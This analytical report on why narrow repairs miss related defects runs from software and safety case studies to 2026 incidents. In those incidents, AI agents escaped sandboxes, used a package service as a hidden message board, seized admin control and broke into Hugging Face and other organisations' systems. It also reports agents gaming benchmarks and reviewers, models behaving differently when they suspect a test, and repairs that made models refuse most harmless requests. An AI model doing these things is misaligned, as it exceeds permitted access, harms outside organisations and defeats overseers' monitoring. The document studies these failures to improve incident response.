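AI agents now write many repairs, and they too can satisfy the report without fixing the problem. The benchmark SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report and runs a set of tests on its patch. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) rechecked accepted patches from three tools. Of these, 7.8% failed other tests that the projects' own developers had written. Nearly 30% behaved differently from the human patch, and manual inspection found that more than a quarter of those were certainly wrong. Together, these errors had raised the tools' reported success rates by about six percentage points.

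In 2026 the research organisation METR asked maintainers of some of the same projects to review patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. Maintainers also reject patches for poor style or for breaking other code, so this figure isn't a rate of incomplete repair. Both studies tested agents that newer models have overtaken, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But a newer agent that sees only the bug report and the tests still has little reason to look for the same fault elsewhere unless somebody asks it to.

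### The Therac-25

The patch records can show how often repairs fail, but not what the people making the repairs knew at the time, which case histories show better. The best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* by Leveson and Turner (1993). The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a much stronger one at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path. If it was in the wrong position, the strong beam could hit the patient directly.

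In July 1985 a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, repeatedly stopped and indicated that it had given no dose, though the patient had received an overdose. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the failure. They suspected one of the small switches that detected the turntable's position, and changed the design so that one failed switch couldn't give the computer a wrong position. The company admitted it wasn't sure of the cause but claimed the change had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

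Three more patients received overdoses by the following April. Two of them were in Tyler, Texas, where the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator worked out how to reproduce the fault. If the operator chose the wrong type of beam and corrected it within about eight seconds, the software could miss the correction. As an immediate fix, AECL had hospitals disable the key that operators used to move back up the screen. In January 1987 a different software fault caused another overdose in Yakima, Washington. The program skipped its check of the equipment's position whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass.

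In June, before the Hamilton accident, a hospital in Georgia had asked AECL whether the machine could have burned a patient, and AECL had replied that it couldn't. A wider search in July would have connected the two reports and included the software, which AECL's earlier safety analysis had largely left out. It would also have covered the older Therac-20, whose software was later found to have the same editing fault. The fault had only blown fuses on that machine because separate hardware cut off the beam.

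Such a search might not have found the Tyler fault, which depended on how fast the operator typed. AECL's own engineers failed to reproduce it after the first accident there. But AECL's uncertainty about the cause was a reason to add protection that didn't depend on finding either software fault. A hardware cut-off like the Therac-20's, independent of the software, would have guarded against both. After the Hamilton accident, outside reviewers had recommended an independent check of the turntable.

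### Anthropic's three faults

One of the three faults that worsened Claude's answers in August and September 2025 began with an earlier repair. According to Anthropic's postmortem, staff noticed in December 2024 that some models running on Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) when they should always have chosen it. Staff added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in the precision of the calculations, rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it.

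The mismatch was real, but the workaround had been hiding a second fault. An operation that quickly picks out the most likely tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported similar problems. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, although staff hadn't managed to reproduce the fault there. This was sensible because Sonnet 4 used the same code, and waiting for proof would have exposed more users to any fault.

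A wider search in August would have included running the new code without the workaround on every model and comparing the answers with those from a slower, exact method. This would not have been simple, because the fault came and went depending on the batch size and whether debugging tools were on. The other two faults were affecting some of the same models at the time, so the complaints didn't form a clear pattern. Anthropic's routine tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations behind the complaints.

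The workaround would have been the easiest part for another team to handle differently. When a temporary repair has been in place for eight months, nobody can be sure which faults it is hiding. Staff could have removed it for a small share of requests first, compared the answers automatically, and treated any difference as a possible related defect.

### The React server flaws

React is a software library many websites use to build their pages, and part of it runs on the websites' servers. On 3 December 2025, its developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-55182, that let an attacker run code on a server by sending it a specially written request. They released a patch the same day, and attackers began trying to exploit the flaw within hours.

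Other researchers examined the patch and the code around it. On 11 December the React team announced two more flaws, one that could make a server hang and one that could reveal some of its source code. The team's fix for the hang was incomplete, so developers who had just updated had to update again. In January 2026 the team patched more flaws that could make a server hang.

The original patch stopped the attack it was meant to stop. The later flaws were separate but related defects in the same area, and they didn't let anyone take over a server. A wider search before 3 December would have covered all the code that decodes incoming requests. But the team had received the report only on 29 November, and nobody could know how long the flaw would stay secret. The team also had far fewer people looking at the code before the disclosure than after it. Another week of searching might have found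 the fault that made servers hang, but it would have left servers open to a much worse one.

The incomplete repair of 11 December is harder to excuse. By then the team knew that researchers were trying variations, and a server that hangs is a much less urgent problem than one an attacker can control. A few more days of testing would probably have been worth it.

### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed one of Waymo's driverless cars passing a bus that was letting children off, and in October the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software to address the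 problem.

In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall was a software update, which the company had finished installing by 17 November. The district also set up buses in a car park so that Waymo could record their lights and stop arms. Violations continued in January 2026, when the district's count reached 24 and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation. According to the NTSB's preliminary report on one January case, the car had sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether the bus's signals were active, and the assistant wrongly answered no.

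That case shows that the same violation can have different causes. The car had asked for help and received a wrong answer, so a better detector of flashing lights might not have prevented it. A wider search after the Atlanta video would have covered every encounter with a stopped school bus in the fleet's logs, including those involving a human assistant. Waymo was in a good position to do this because its cars record their surroundings and a stopped school bus is easy to define.

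Hindsight can make the repair look worse than it was, though it doesn't make this search look much easier than it was. The Austin violations came to light because the district's buses carry cameras, and many districts have none. The count also omits the stopped buses that the cars handled correctly, so the update may have prevented many violations without preventing all of them. Still, the count shows that Waymo couldn't treat the problem as solved in November, and the district's reports gave the company evidence of that before it filed the recall.

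### When a narrow repair should come first

If a defect is still doing harm, it is better to release a repair before the wider search is finished than to wait. Qi and colleagues describe a flaw in Chamilo, a system for running online courses, that let attackers upload dangerous files. The developers first blocked direct access to the folders where uploaded files were stored, which took only a change to the server's settings. A proper filter followed 16 days later. In the meantime, users who installed the workaround were much safer than they would have been without it.

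The choice depends on how much the narrow repair delays the full one. Suppose a narrow repair is available immediately and stops a share s of the harm, while a full repair would take T days on its own. If the narrow repair delays the full one by d days, it still reduces the total harm as long as:

(1 − s) × (T + d) < T

Rearranged, this gives d < s × T / (1 − s). Suppose the hospital's vendor could prevent 70% of the errors today by taking "not" off the list, but needed ten days to replace the deletion step. The narrow repair would be worthwhile unless it delayed the replacement by more than 23 days. If switching the summariser off does little harm, the hospital should do that instead, because it would also avoid the remaining 30% of errors.

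The formula assumes that the narrow repair does no harm itself. On 5 December 2025, to protect customers from the React flaw, the internet company Cloudflare changed how its systems inspected requests. A related change triggered an old fault, which for about 25 minutes disrupted about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. The risk may still have been reasonable, but the disruption is a reason to release even urgent repairs to a few machines first.

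A patch can also help attackers. In one Linux case from Qi and colleagues, an incomplete repair was in the public code for 18 days before the developers completed it, and anyone who studied it could have located the flaw. If attackers would want to know about a secret defect, a narrow public patch for it is riskier than a narrow repair to the hospital's summariser, which nobody is trying to exploit.

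The greater danger is that the narrow repair becomes permanent. Once the complaints stop, staff have to fit the wider search around other work, and Stone notes that thorough patching takes investment and planning. The hospital could guard against this by recording the removal of "not" as a correction only, keeping the incident open, and naming someone to finish the search by a fixed date. If the date passes without a full repair, the hospital should switch the summariser off again.

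## Experiments on repairing a class of failures from a few examples

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's summariser takes "not" off the list of deleted words and wants to know whether the repair worked. Running the pharmacist's note through the new version would test only one sentence, and the vendor also needs to know whether the repair works on sentences that nobody has complained about.

Researchers usually start from an observed failure, generate many similar inputs, and measure how often the system fails on them. They then repair the system using only some of these variants and test it on the rest. For example, if a summariser got prohibitions wrong in 90 of 200 unseen notes before the repair and in 9 afterwards, the repair removed 90% of these failures. The test should also include ordinary notes, because a summariser that added "not" to every instruction would get every prohibition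 right but get other instructions wrong.

A good result means little unless the unseen variants differ enough from the original failure:

| What the repair fixes | A test in the hospital | What could still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The example | The note that the pharmacist caught | Any other note |
| Its near copies | The same instruction with other drugs and doses | "No" and "off" may still be on the list |
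| Its cause | Notes containing any word on the list, and the allergy-alert tool | Faults that have another cause |

The number of variants can also overstate how much was tested. If the vendor made 200 notes by putting different drug names into ten sentences, the notes are closer to ten tests than to 200. No failures in 200 independent tests would put the failure rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence, but no failures in ten would only put it below 26%.

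### Generating the variants

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, automated the step from individual failures to general patterns of failure. They studied CLIP, a model that many image generators used to turn a written request into numbers. Their program searched collections of sentences for pairs that CLIP represented almost identically although they meant different things, such as a table with a few cups and a table with many. At least one of the pictures generated from such a pair had to be wrong. GPT-4 then read 150 of these pairs at a time, described the patterns it found and wrote new pairs to fit each description.

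This produced 14 kinds of failure, including the neglect of negation, which the hospital would recognise. Five image generators made errors on 80.0% of the new pairs, compared with 20.5% of pairs from a baseline method. Without the real failures, language models named only 2 of the 14 patterns. The choice of starting material also limited the results, since one collection of sentences revealed confusion about time and only the other revealed confusion about numbers. A hospital that generated variants only from medication notes might never test a negated diagnosis.

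Newer tools test whole conversations. Petri, which Anthropic has released publicly, starts from a seed, a short instruction describing the behaviour to look for. An AI auditor invents a situation, talks to the model under test over several turns and may simulate the tools it uses. A second AI model then judges the transcript. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, wrote one seed for each of ten kinds of failure and told the auditor to invent a new scenario each time instead of reusing a familiar template. The judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10.

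A seed can produce far more varied tests than swapping drug names can, but someone has to work out what the failure is before writing the seed. Chen and colleagues list as future work a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a new failure directly into a realistic test.

### Blocking attacks after one example

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful material that its developers trained it to refuse. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defender could block six kinds of jailbreak after seeing one successful example of each. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind, and the researchers trained a filter on them to check prompts before the main model reads them. Across three main models, new attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks that altered the method succeeded 93.6% less often. Refusals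 of harmless requests rose only slightly.

A simpler filter, which looked for patterns in the text, also worked well on the original kinds of attack but lost much more of its effect on altered ones, because it had learned to recognize near copies of the examples. Even the better filter might not stop a persistent attacker. If an altered attack worked half the time without the filter, a 93.6% reduction would leave it working about 3% of the time. An attacker with 50 independent tries would still have about an 80% chance of getting through.

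The filter also leaves the main model unchanged, so any attack that gets past it can still exploit the original weakness. This tradeoff is reasonable for a vendor that needs protection today. Removing the weakness means retraining the model, which Chen and colleagues attempted for jailbreaks and nine other failures.

### When one repair makes another fault worse

Retraining a model to fix one fault can make another worse. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a set of pictures for teaching image models to tell city cars from country cars. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, and a second object also matched in 95%, such as a stop sign beside a city car or a cow beside a country car. A model could therefore do well while largely ignoring the car. The researchers tested existing methods for reducing a model's reliance on such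 shortcuts, and many reduced its reliance on one shortcut but increased its reliance on the other.

The usual measure of success, accuracy on the worst group, can hide this. Here the worst group is the pictures where both the background and the object are misleading. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) showed in a simplified mathematical model that accuracy on the worst group never falls as a repair covers more shortcuts, but accuracy on other groups can fall. His experiments with image-recognition networks followed the same pattern. A vendor should therefore report results separately for each kind of note, including the kinds that worked before the repair.

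Alavi also examined mistakes in the variants. Many repairs train a model on edits that shouldn't change the right answer, such as putting the same car in front of a different background, and an automatic checker selects the edits. In his model, with clean training data, a single wrongly accepted edit can lead the system to ignore the feature it should use. At the hospital, a checker might accept "should take" and "should not take" as two wordings of the same instruction. Training on that pair would teach the summariser to ignore "not", so somebody should read a sample of the variants before the vendor trains on them.

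### Repairs designed by AI agents

Chen and colleagues had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 design the repairs for small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten failures included deception, agreeing with a user's false belief, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and saw how the result scored on three to five benchmarks. The researchers held back another benchmark from the agents.

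The hidden benchmark had to test the same mechanism in a new setting. For example, the researchers treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and don't expect a repair for one to fix the other. This makes the benchmark a fair test of whether a repair generalises, but passing it doesn't show that the model has stopped deceiving people in general.

For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the unrepaired model on the hidden one. The researchers then ran further tests on one leading method per failure. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and improved nearly all the Petri results. The Petri results are weaker evidence than the benchmarks because the agents, the auditor and the judge were all Claude models and may share blind spots.

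The visible benchmarks had to be varied for this to work. The researchers measured each repair by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

When agents working on hidden instructions could see only one benchmark, their best repair achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on it. On two benchmarks they hadn't seen, it achieved 2.0% and −11.9%, worsening the second. A plain average of about 20% would look like moderate success. The main experiments instead used the geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes a root, and scored a repair as zero if at least one of its benchmarks did not improve.

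A larger trial with jailbreaks had the same result. Three teams of agents each worked on a different benchmark and made clear progress on it, but on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen, their best repairs made almost no difference on average. Models could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing everything. On one benchmark, the methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusals achieved 95.2% of the possible improvement, compared with 43.1% for the methods they accepted. In the most extreme case, the repaired model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

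The accepted repairs may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any single drop could be chance, because the check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, but drops in all ten experiments are much less likely to be chance. A hospital whose summariser had learned to keep every "not" would want to know whether it had also become worse at following a doctor's request for a short summary.

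In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 designed repairs for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the repaired version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 chose its repairs using Petri scores, so the same score can't show how well they would work on a different kind of test. The researchers also didn't check whether any of the repairs lasted through extensive further training.

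Agents that design repairs may also try to game the tests. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, an agent imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The researchers had used the operating system to block the agents' access to the hidden tests, which is a better safeguard than telling them not to look.

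Agents can also make honest mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, especially on tasks where success is hard to judge. It is easy to check whether a negation is missing, so the hospital's vendor could reasonably let agents attempt the repair. The argument applies more strongly to a failure such as deception, where a benchmark measures only part of what people care about.

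### Anthropic's simulated break-ins

After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built simulations to see whether other models would do the same. In one, the model had to find a hidden piece of information that it could get only by going outside the systems it had permission to attack. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. A second group of simulations gave models ordinary coding work that they couldn't finish without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in.

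| Model | Severe action in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The first column comes from 150 runs, and the gap between Mythos 5 and the two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, is far too large to be chance. But the newer models differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, so the table doesn't measure the effect of a particular repair. It does show that a model's result in one scenario can be a poor guide to its result in another. Mythos 5.1 did best in the sandbox test but took a severe action in a third of the security exercises.

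Anthropic also ran an experiment that came closer to testing a repair. Its investigators had found that Mythos 5 tended to explain away any evidence or rule that stood in the way of its task. They compared two models trained further from the same half-trained version, the released Mythos 5 and a branch given a broader set of alignment exercises. Some exercises of this type set an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting failure. On 12 simulated scenarios, scored from 1 (best) to 10, the half-trained version averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the other branch 2.8.

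Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. Its tests at the time had shown only a small loss of alignment. The tests built after the break-ins detected a problem that the general ones had largely missed, which is a good reason to turn every serious incident into a permanent test.

To investigate causes, Anthropic replayed the real transcripts with small changes. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing a malicious package, it acknowledged that the internet was real in about 11% of replays, and in 88% when given stronger evidence, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live and public stopped it from using its original route, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those replays.

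Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. In replays, it accessed the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record of the company's registration made no real difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct prohibition cut it to zero. Teaching models to recognise the real internet would therefore not have helped Opus 4.7, which already did, and would perhaps have helped Mythos 5 only a little.

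When Anthropic gave Opus 5 the Mythos 5 transcript up to just before the harmful step, the model always declined to continue. At a similar point in a transcript from an internal research model, it almost never declined. If Anthropic had tested Opus 5 only on the Mythos 5 transcript, which came from the most serious incident, the problem would have looked solved. Neither result is a good estimate of what Opus 5 would do by itself, because it was continuing another model's work and Anthropic looked at only its next turn.

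A more fundamental weakness of the simulations is that a model may act differently when it thinks the situation is fake. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described the environment, or the people in it, as fake. A model that would attack only fake companies could therefore get a bad score, and a model that suspected a test could get a good score by acting more carefully than it would at work. More runs of the same simulation won't correct either error.

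It also means the security exercise probably didn't reproduce what went wrong with Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it described as real. Opus 4.7's rate of 22% is lower than Opus 5's, but this is weak evidence that Opus 4.7 is safer. Anthropic adds that the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and that nobody knows how often the necessary conditions arise in practice. The rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will cause harm.

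A third simulation copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. None of eight Claude production models carried out the attack, but a variant that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. This shows that the simulation could produce the failure, so the zeros weren't simply due to a broken test. The margin of error on the 38% suggests about 50 runs. If each production model had the same number, a model with a true attack rate of up to 6% could still have shown no attacks.

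### From one patched flaw to others like it

Software engineers can search for related defects more directly because they can read the code. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns past security repairs into rules for finding the same mistake elsewhere. It produced 1,033 rules from 2,710 repairs. One rule, based on 13 flaws in different Python projects, looks for places where a program runs text from an outside source as an operating system command without making it safe first.

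The main difficulty is deciding what to infer from the old repair. Developers often put a safety check some distance from the dangerous operation, so a rule copied from the changed lines may match the repair instead of the flaw. A very specific rule misses the same mistake in slightly different code, and a very broad one gives reviewers too many false alarms. In an earlier study of the Linux kernel that Wu and colleagues cite, 135 rules flagged 22,568 places. Reviewers checked 400 of those places and confirmed 246.

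The newer system first uses a simple program to find every place that a rule might apply and discard the obviously harmless ones. AI agents then examine each remaining place separately. Finally, the system tries to make the fault happen in a running program. This last step is resource-intensive, so the system tries it only on the possible flaws that the agents report. In 14 programs, the agents reported 2,933 possible flaws, and the system obtained evidence from running code for 644 of them. Some of the other 2,289 may still be real, because some code is hard to run in isolation. The 644 may not all be exploitable, since a crash doesn't prove that an attacker could use it.

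This system looks for a known type of mistake in any program, whereas Liu and colleagues' Linux tool looked for places that a particular repair had missed. It works best for mistakes that are visible near a single line of code, and its designers exclude configuration errors and one-off design flaws. It doesn't identify why programmers keep making the mistake, so it is better at finding the extent of condition than the extent of cause.

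To check its own repairs, the system confirms that the attack fails on the repaired program, then removes the repair and confirms that the attack works again. The second step is needed in case the attack failed only because the program was broken or the test was set up badly. The hospital's vendor could do the same by putting "not" back on the list in a test copy of the summariser and running the unseen notes again. If the errors don't return, running those notes didn't test the repair.

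## How AI laboratories searched their own logs in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI repaired a fault in its research systems and restarted its cybersecurity tests. The behaviour behind the fault returned the next day, and the company didn't notice for eleven days. During that time its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic then searched their records for similar cases. Both had detailed logs of what their models had written and done, but at first searched them too narrowly. At OpenAI, some staff had information that didn't reach the people in charge. Anthropic started from an incomplete set of transcripts.

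### The repair of 5 July

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent whose task depended on files it couldn't reach tried to get around the restriction and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in the package service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet from sandboxes that were meant to be closed. An internal team noticed signs of both the messages and the internet access at about that time.

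A second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable, and on 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

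The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI reported the main flaw to the service's developer on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The security repair was competent, and rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, though nobody had intended that. But on 8 July agents reached the internet again and built a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

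The repair had removed one way out of the sandbox without changing the agents' reasons for looking for one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests what those reasons were. The test that drove the incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents that caused the first signs in May had also been stuck on tasks they couldn't complete as set. Someone who asked on 5 July both how and why agents were attacking the package service could have looked for other tasks with no honest solution.

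The repair also couldn't undo what the agents had already learned. The research model behind most of the July activity had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to this model and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as the run went on. The exposure window therefore had to cover the model's training as well as its tests.

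### What the people in charge did not know

The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Other people in the company did know parts of this:

| Date | Who knew | What they knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent had used the message board, and agents had reached the internet | OpenAI describes no response |
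| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in a cybersecurity test were using the package service as a message board | The test continued |
| 5 July | Leaders of the incident response | Agents had taken control of the package service | Repair, then restart |

Anyone who saw all three rows would have had reason to doubt that the flaw in the package service was the whole problem. Over six weeks, the agents had misbehaved in different kinds of work and exploited more than one weakness. That pattern suggests a cause in the agents or their tasks, and would have justified keeping the tests closed until somebody could explain it.

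This was harder than it looks in hindsight. The responders had an outage to deal with, and the flaw that agents exploited after the restart was previously unknown, so no search for known flaws would have found it. A leader who had heard about the message board might still have considered it a curiosity, as the on-call staff apparently did in June. But the leaders knew on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service during a test. That alone was probably reason enough to wait, since a few days without the test would have done little harm.

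Earlier, on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project had used several Hugging Face accounts without permission. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack on the company, which is fair as a statement about cause. But the two cases are related defects, because in both, agents with restricted access looked for outside accounts to use. If OpenAI had listed the outside services its agents accessed in May, Hugging Face would have been on the list more than six weeks before the break-in.

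Even after OpenAI understood the incident, it needed several attempts to find everything it had to contain. On 19 July agents running on another unreleased model had regained control of the package service using material that earlier agents had left there. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but they later found one more version, which they had missed partly because few people used it. They shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI also stopped the models derived from the main one. The hospital would have to make the same kind of forward search for its smaller model.

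OpenAI has since changed its rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff needed a reason to stop the test. The new rule is an improvement, but whoever approves a restart also needs to see the earlier alerts. OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate concerns, and in August it was still reviewing why the warnings hadn't led to an earlier response.

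OpenAI also expects better monitoring to help. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they didn't run on the tests involved. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect other kinds.

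### OpenAI's wider review

Hugging Face found the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems led investigators to evidence that matched Hugging Face's.

The number of known cases then grew for months. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. In August the technical report added the cases from May. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reported that by 17 September OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents and a planned framework for such disclosures. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to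 TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still reviewing roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of material and expected the work to take months. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. In his complaint, he counts at least 80 incidents, a figure that Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* attributes to OpenAI's internal investigation. According to Inc. Russia, the complaint includes incidents involving the software archive RubyGems, a site called DseWiki, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites.

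The review was finding old cases as well as any new ones, so the rising count doesn't mean that the agents were getting worse. The figures also count different things. Eighty incidents and 100 organisations could refer to the same events, since one incident can affect several organisations. The complaint treats the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, although it describes about 700 agents and about 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. A company that counted each agent's run separately would report several hundred cases.

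The figures also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they give the volume searched in petabytes, not the number of runs. A notice to an organisation doesn't prove damage. OpenAI said that in some cases models had used internet access in unintended ways or, in retrospect, had lacked the ideal restrictions, which could describe a fairly harmless visit to a website. Sending too many notices rather than too few is still sensible, because recipients can check their own records for effects that OpenAI can't see.

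### Ranking cases by severity

In its July update, OpenAI distinguished three levels of harm, from most to least severe: compromising a whole platform, as happened at Hugging Face; using individual accounts; and using public services without compromising anything. It reported then, and again in October, that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

A ranking like this is useful for deciding whom to warn first, but less useful for finding a cause, because it measures how far the agents got. The note of 12 May would rank very low, yet the behaviour it began was central to the July attack. If an agent stuck on an impossible task went looking for help and ended up on an obscure wiki, that case may be better evidence about the cause than a larger breach, even though the agent broke nothing. OpenAI could rank each case twice, once by harm and once by how closely its circumstances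 resemble those of the known incidents.

The chance that the worst case found so far is the worst overall also depends on how many records remain unread. If reviewers had read half of the records, and severe cases were spread evenly through them, there would be a 50% chance that the worst case was in the unread half. OpenAI's odds are probably better than that, because a large attack leaves many traces and often a victim who complains, as Hugging Face did. But two of the three organisations that Anthropic first found its models had broken into hadn't noticed anything, so a lack of complaints is only weak evidence that there was no worse attack.

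### The dispute over disclosure

Critics wanted OpenAI to publish more, and sooner. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details of how the attack had happened, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided questions about it at a media event. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency", including releasing details for others in the industry to study, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

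OpenAI's July statements described the flaw in the package service and the accounts that agents had used. They didn't mention the message board or the May and June warnings, which appeared in the 26 August report. These were probably the most useful facts for another laboratory, because they described what to look for in its own logs. OpenAI may not have worked out the history by July. Early explanations can be wrong, so the dates and visible warning signs are safer to publish early than a theory of the cause.

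OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, whereas California alleges that OpenAI failed to detect the attack. Both accounts are partly right. OpenAI did notice agents attacking its own systems, but only on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it.

California also alleges that OpenAI overlooked earlier warnings and that most of the incidents had not been public before the suit. OpenAI denies that it neglected safety. It cites its technical report and new safeguards, and objects that California is singling out one company for a risk the whole industry faces. The court may reject California's claims, but OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

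### Anthropic's first search

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing old cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. It knew of no incident of its own at the time. It stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next. The oldest dated from April, so without OpenAI's disclosure the incidents might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

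The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have obtained internet access. This was a sensible limit, but it depended on knowing which runs made access possible. In every incident, staff had told Claude that it had no internet access and had believed this themselves. Records of how each test was supposed to work therefore couldn't show which tests had internet access by mistake.

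To save time, Anthropic used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look instead of reading every record in order. The search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It dated from January, three months before the previously known start of the exposure window. The transcript was about seven months old when staff found it, and a company that kept its logs for only the six months specified in the EU's AI Act might already have deleted it.

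Anthropic might have caught the gap by comparing its list of runs with a separate record, such as the testing partner's logs or the bills for computing time. Preparing files for METR, an outside reviewer, served much the same purpose, so the review had improved the search before METR published anything about the incidents.

### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A simple first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity. As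 explained earlier, finding the known incidents again is only weak evidence of a high detection rate.

| Search | What prompted it | What it covered | What it found | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
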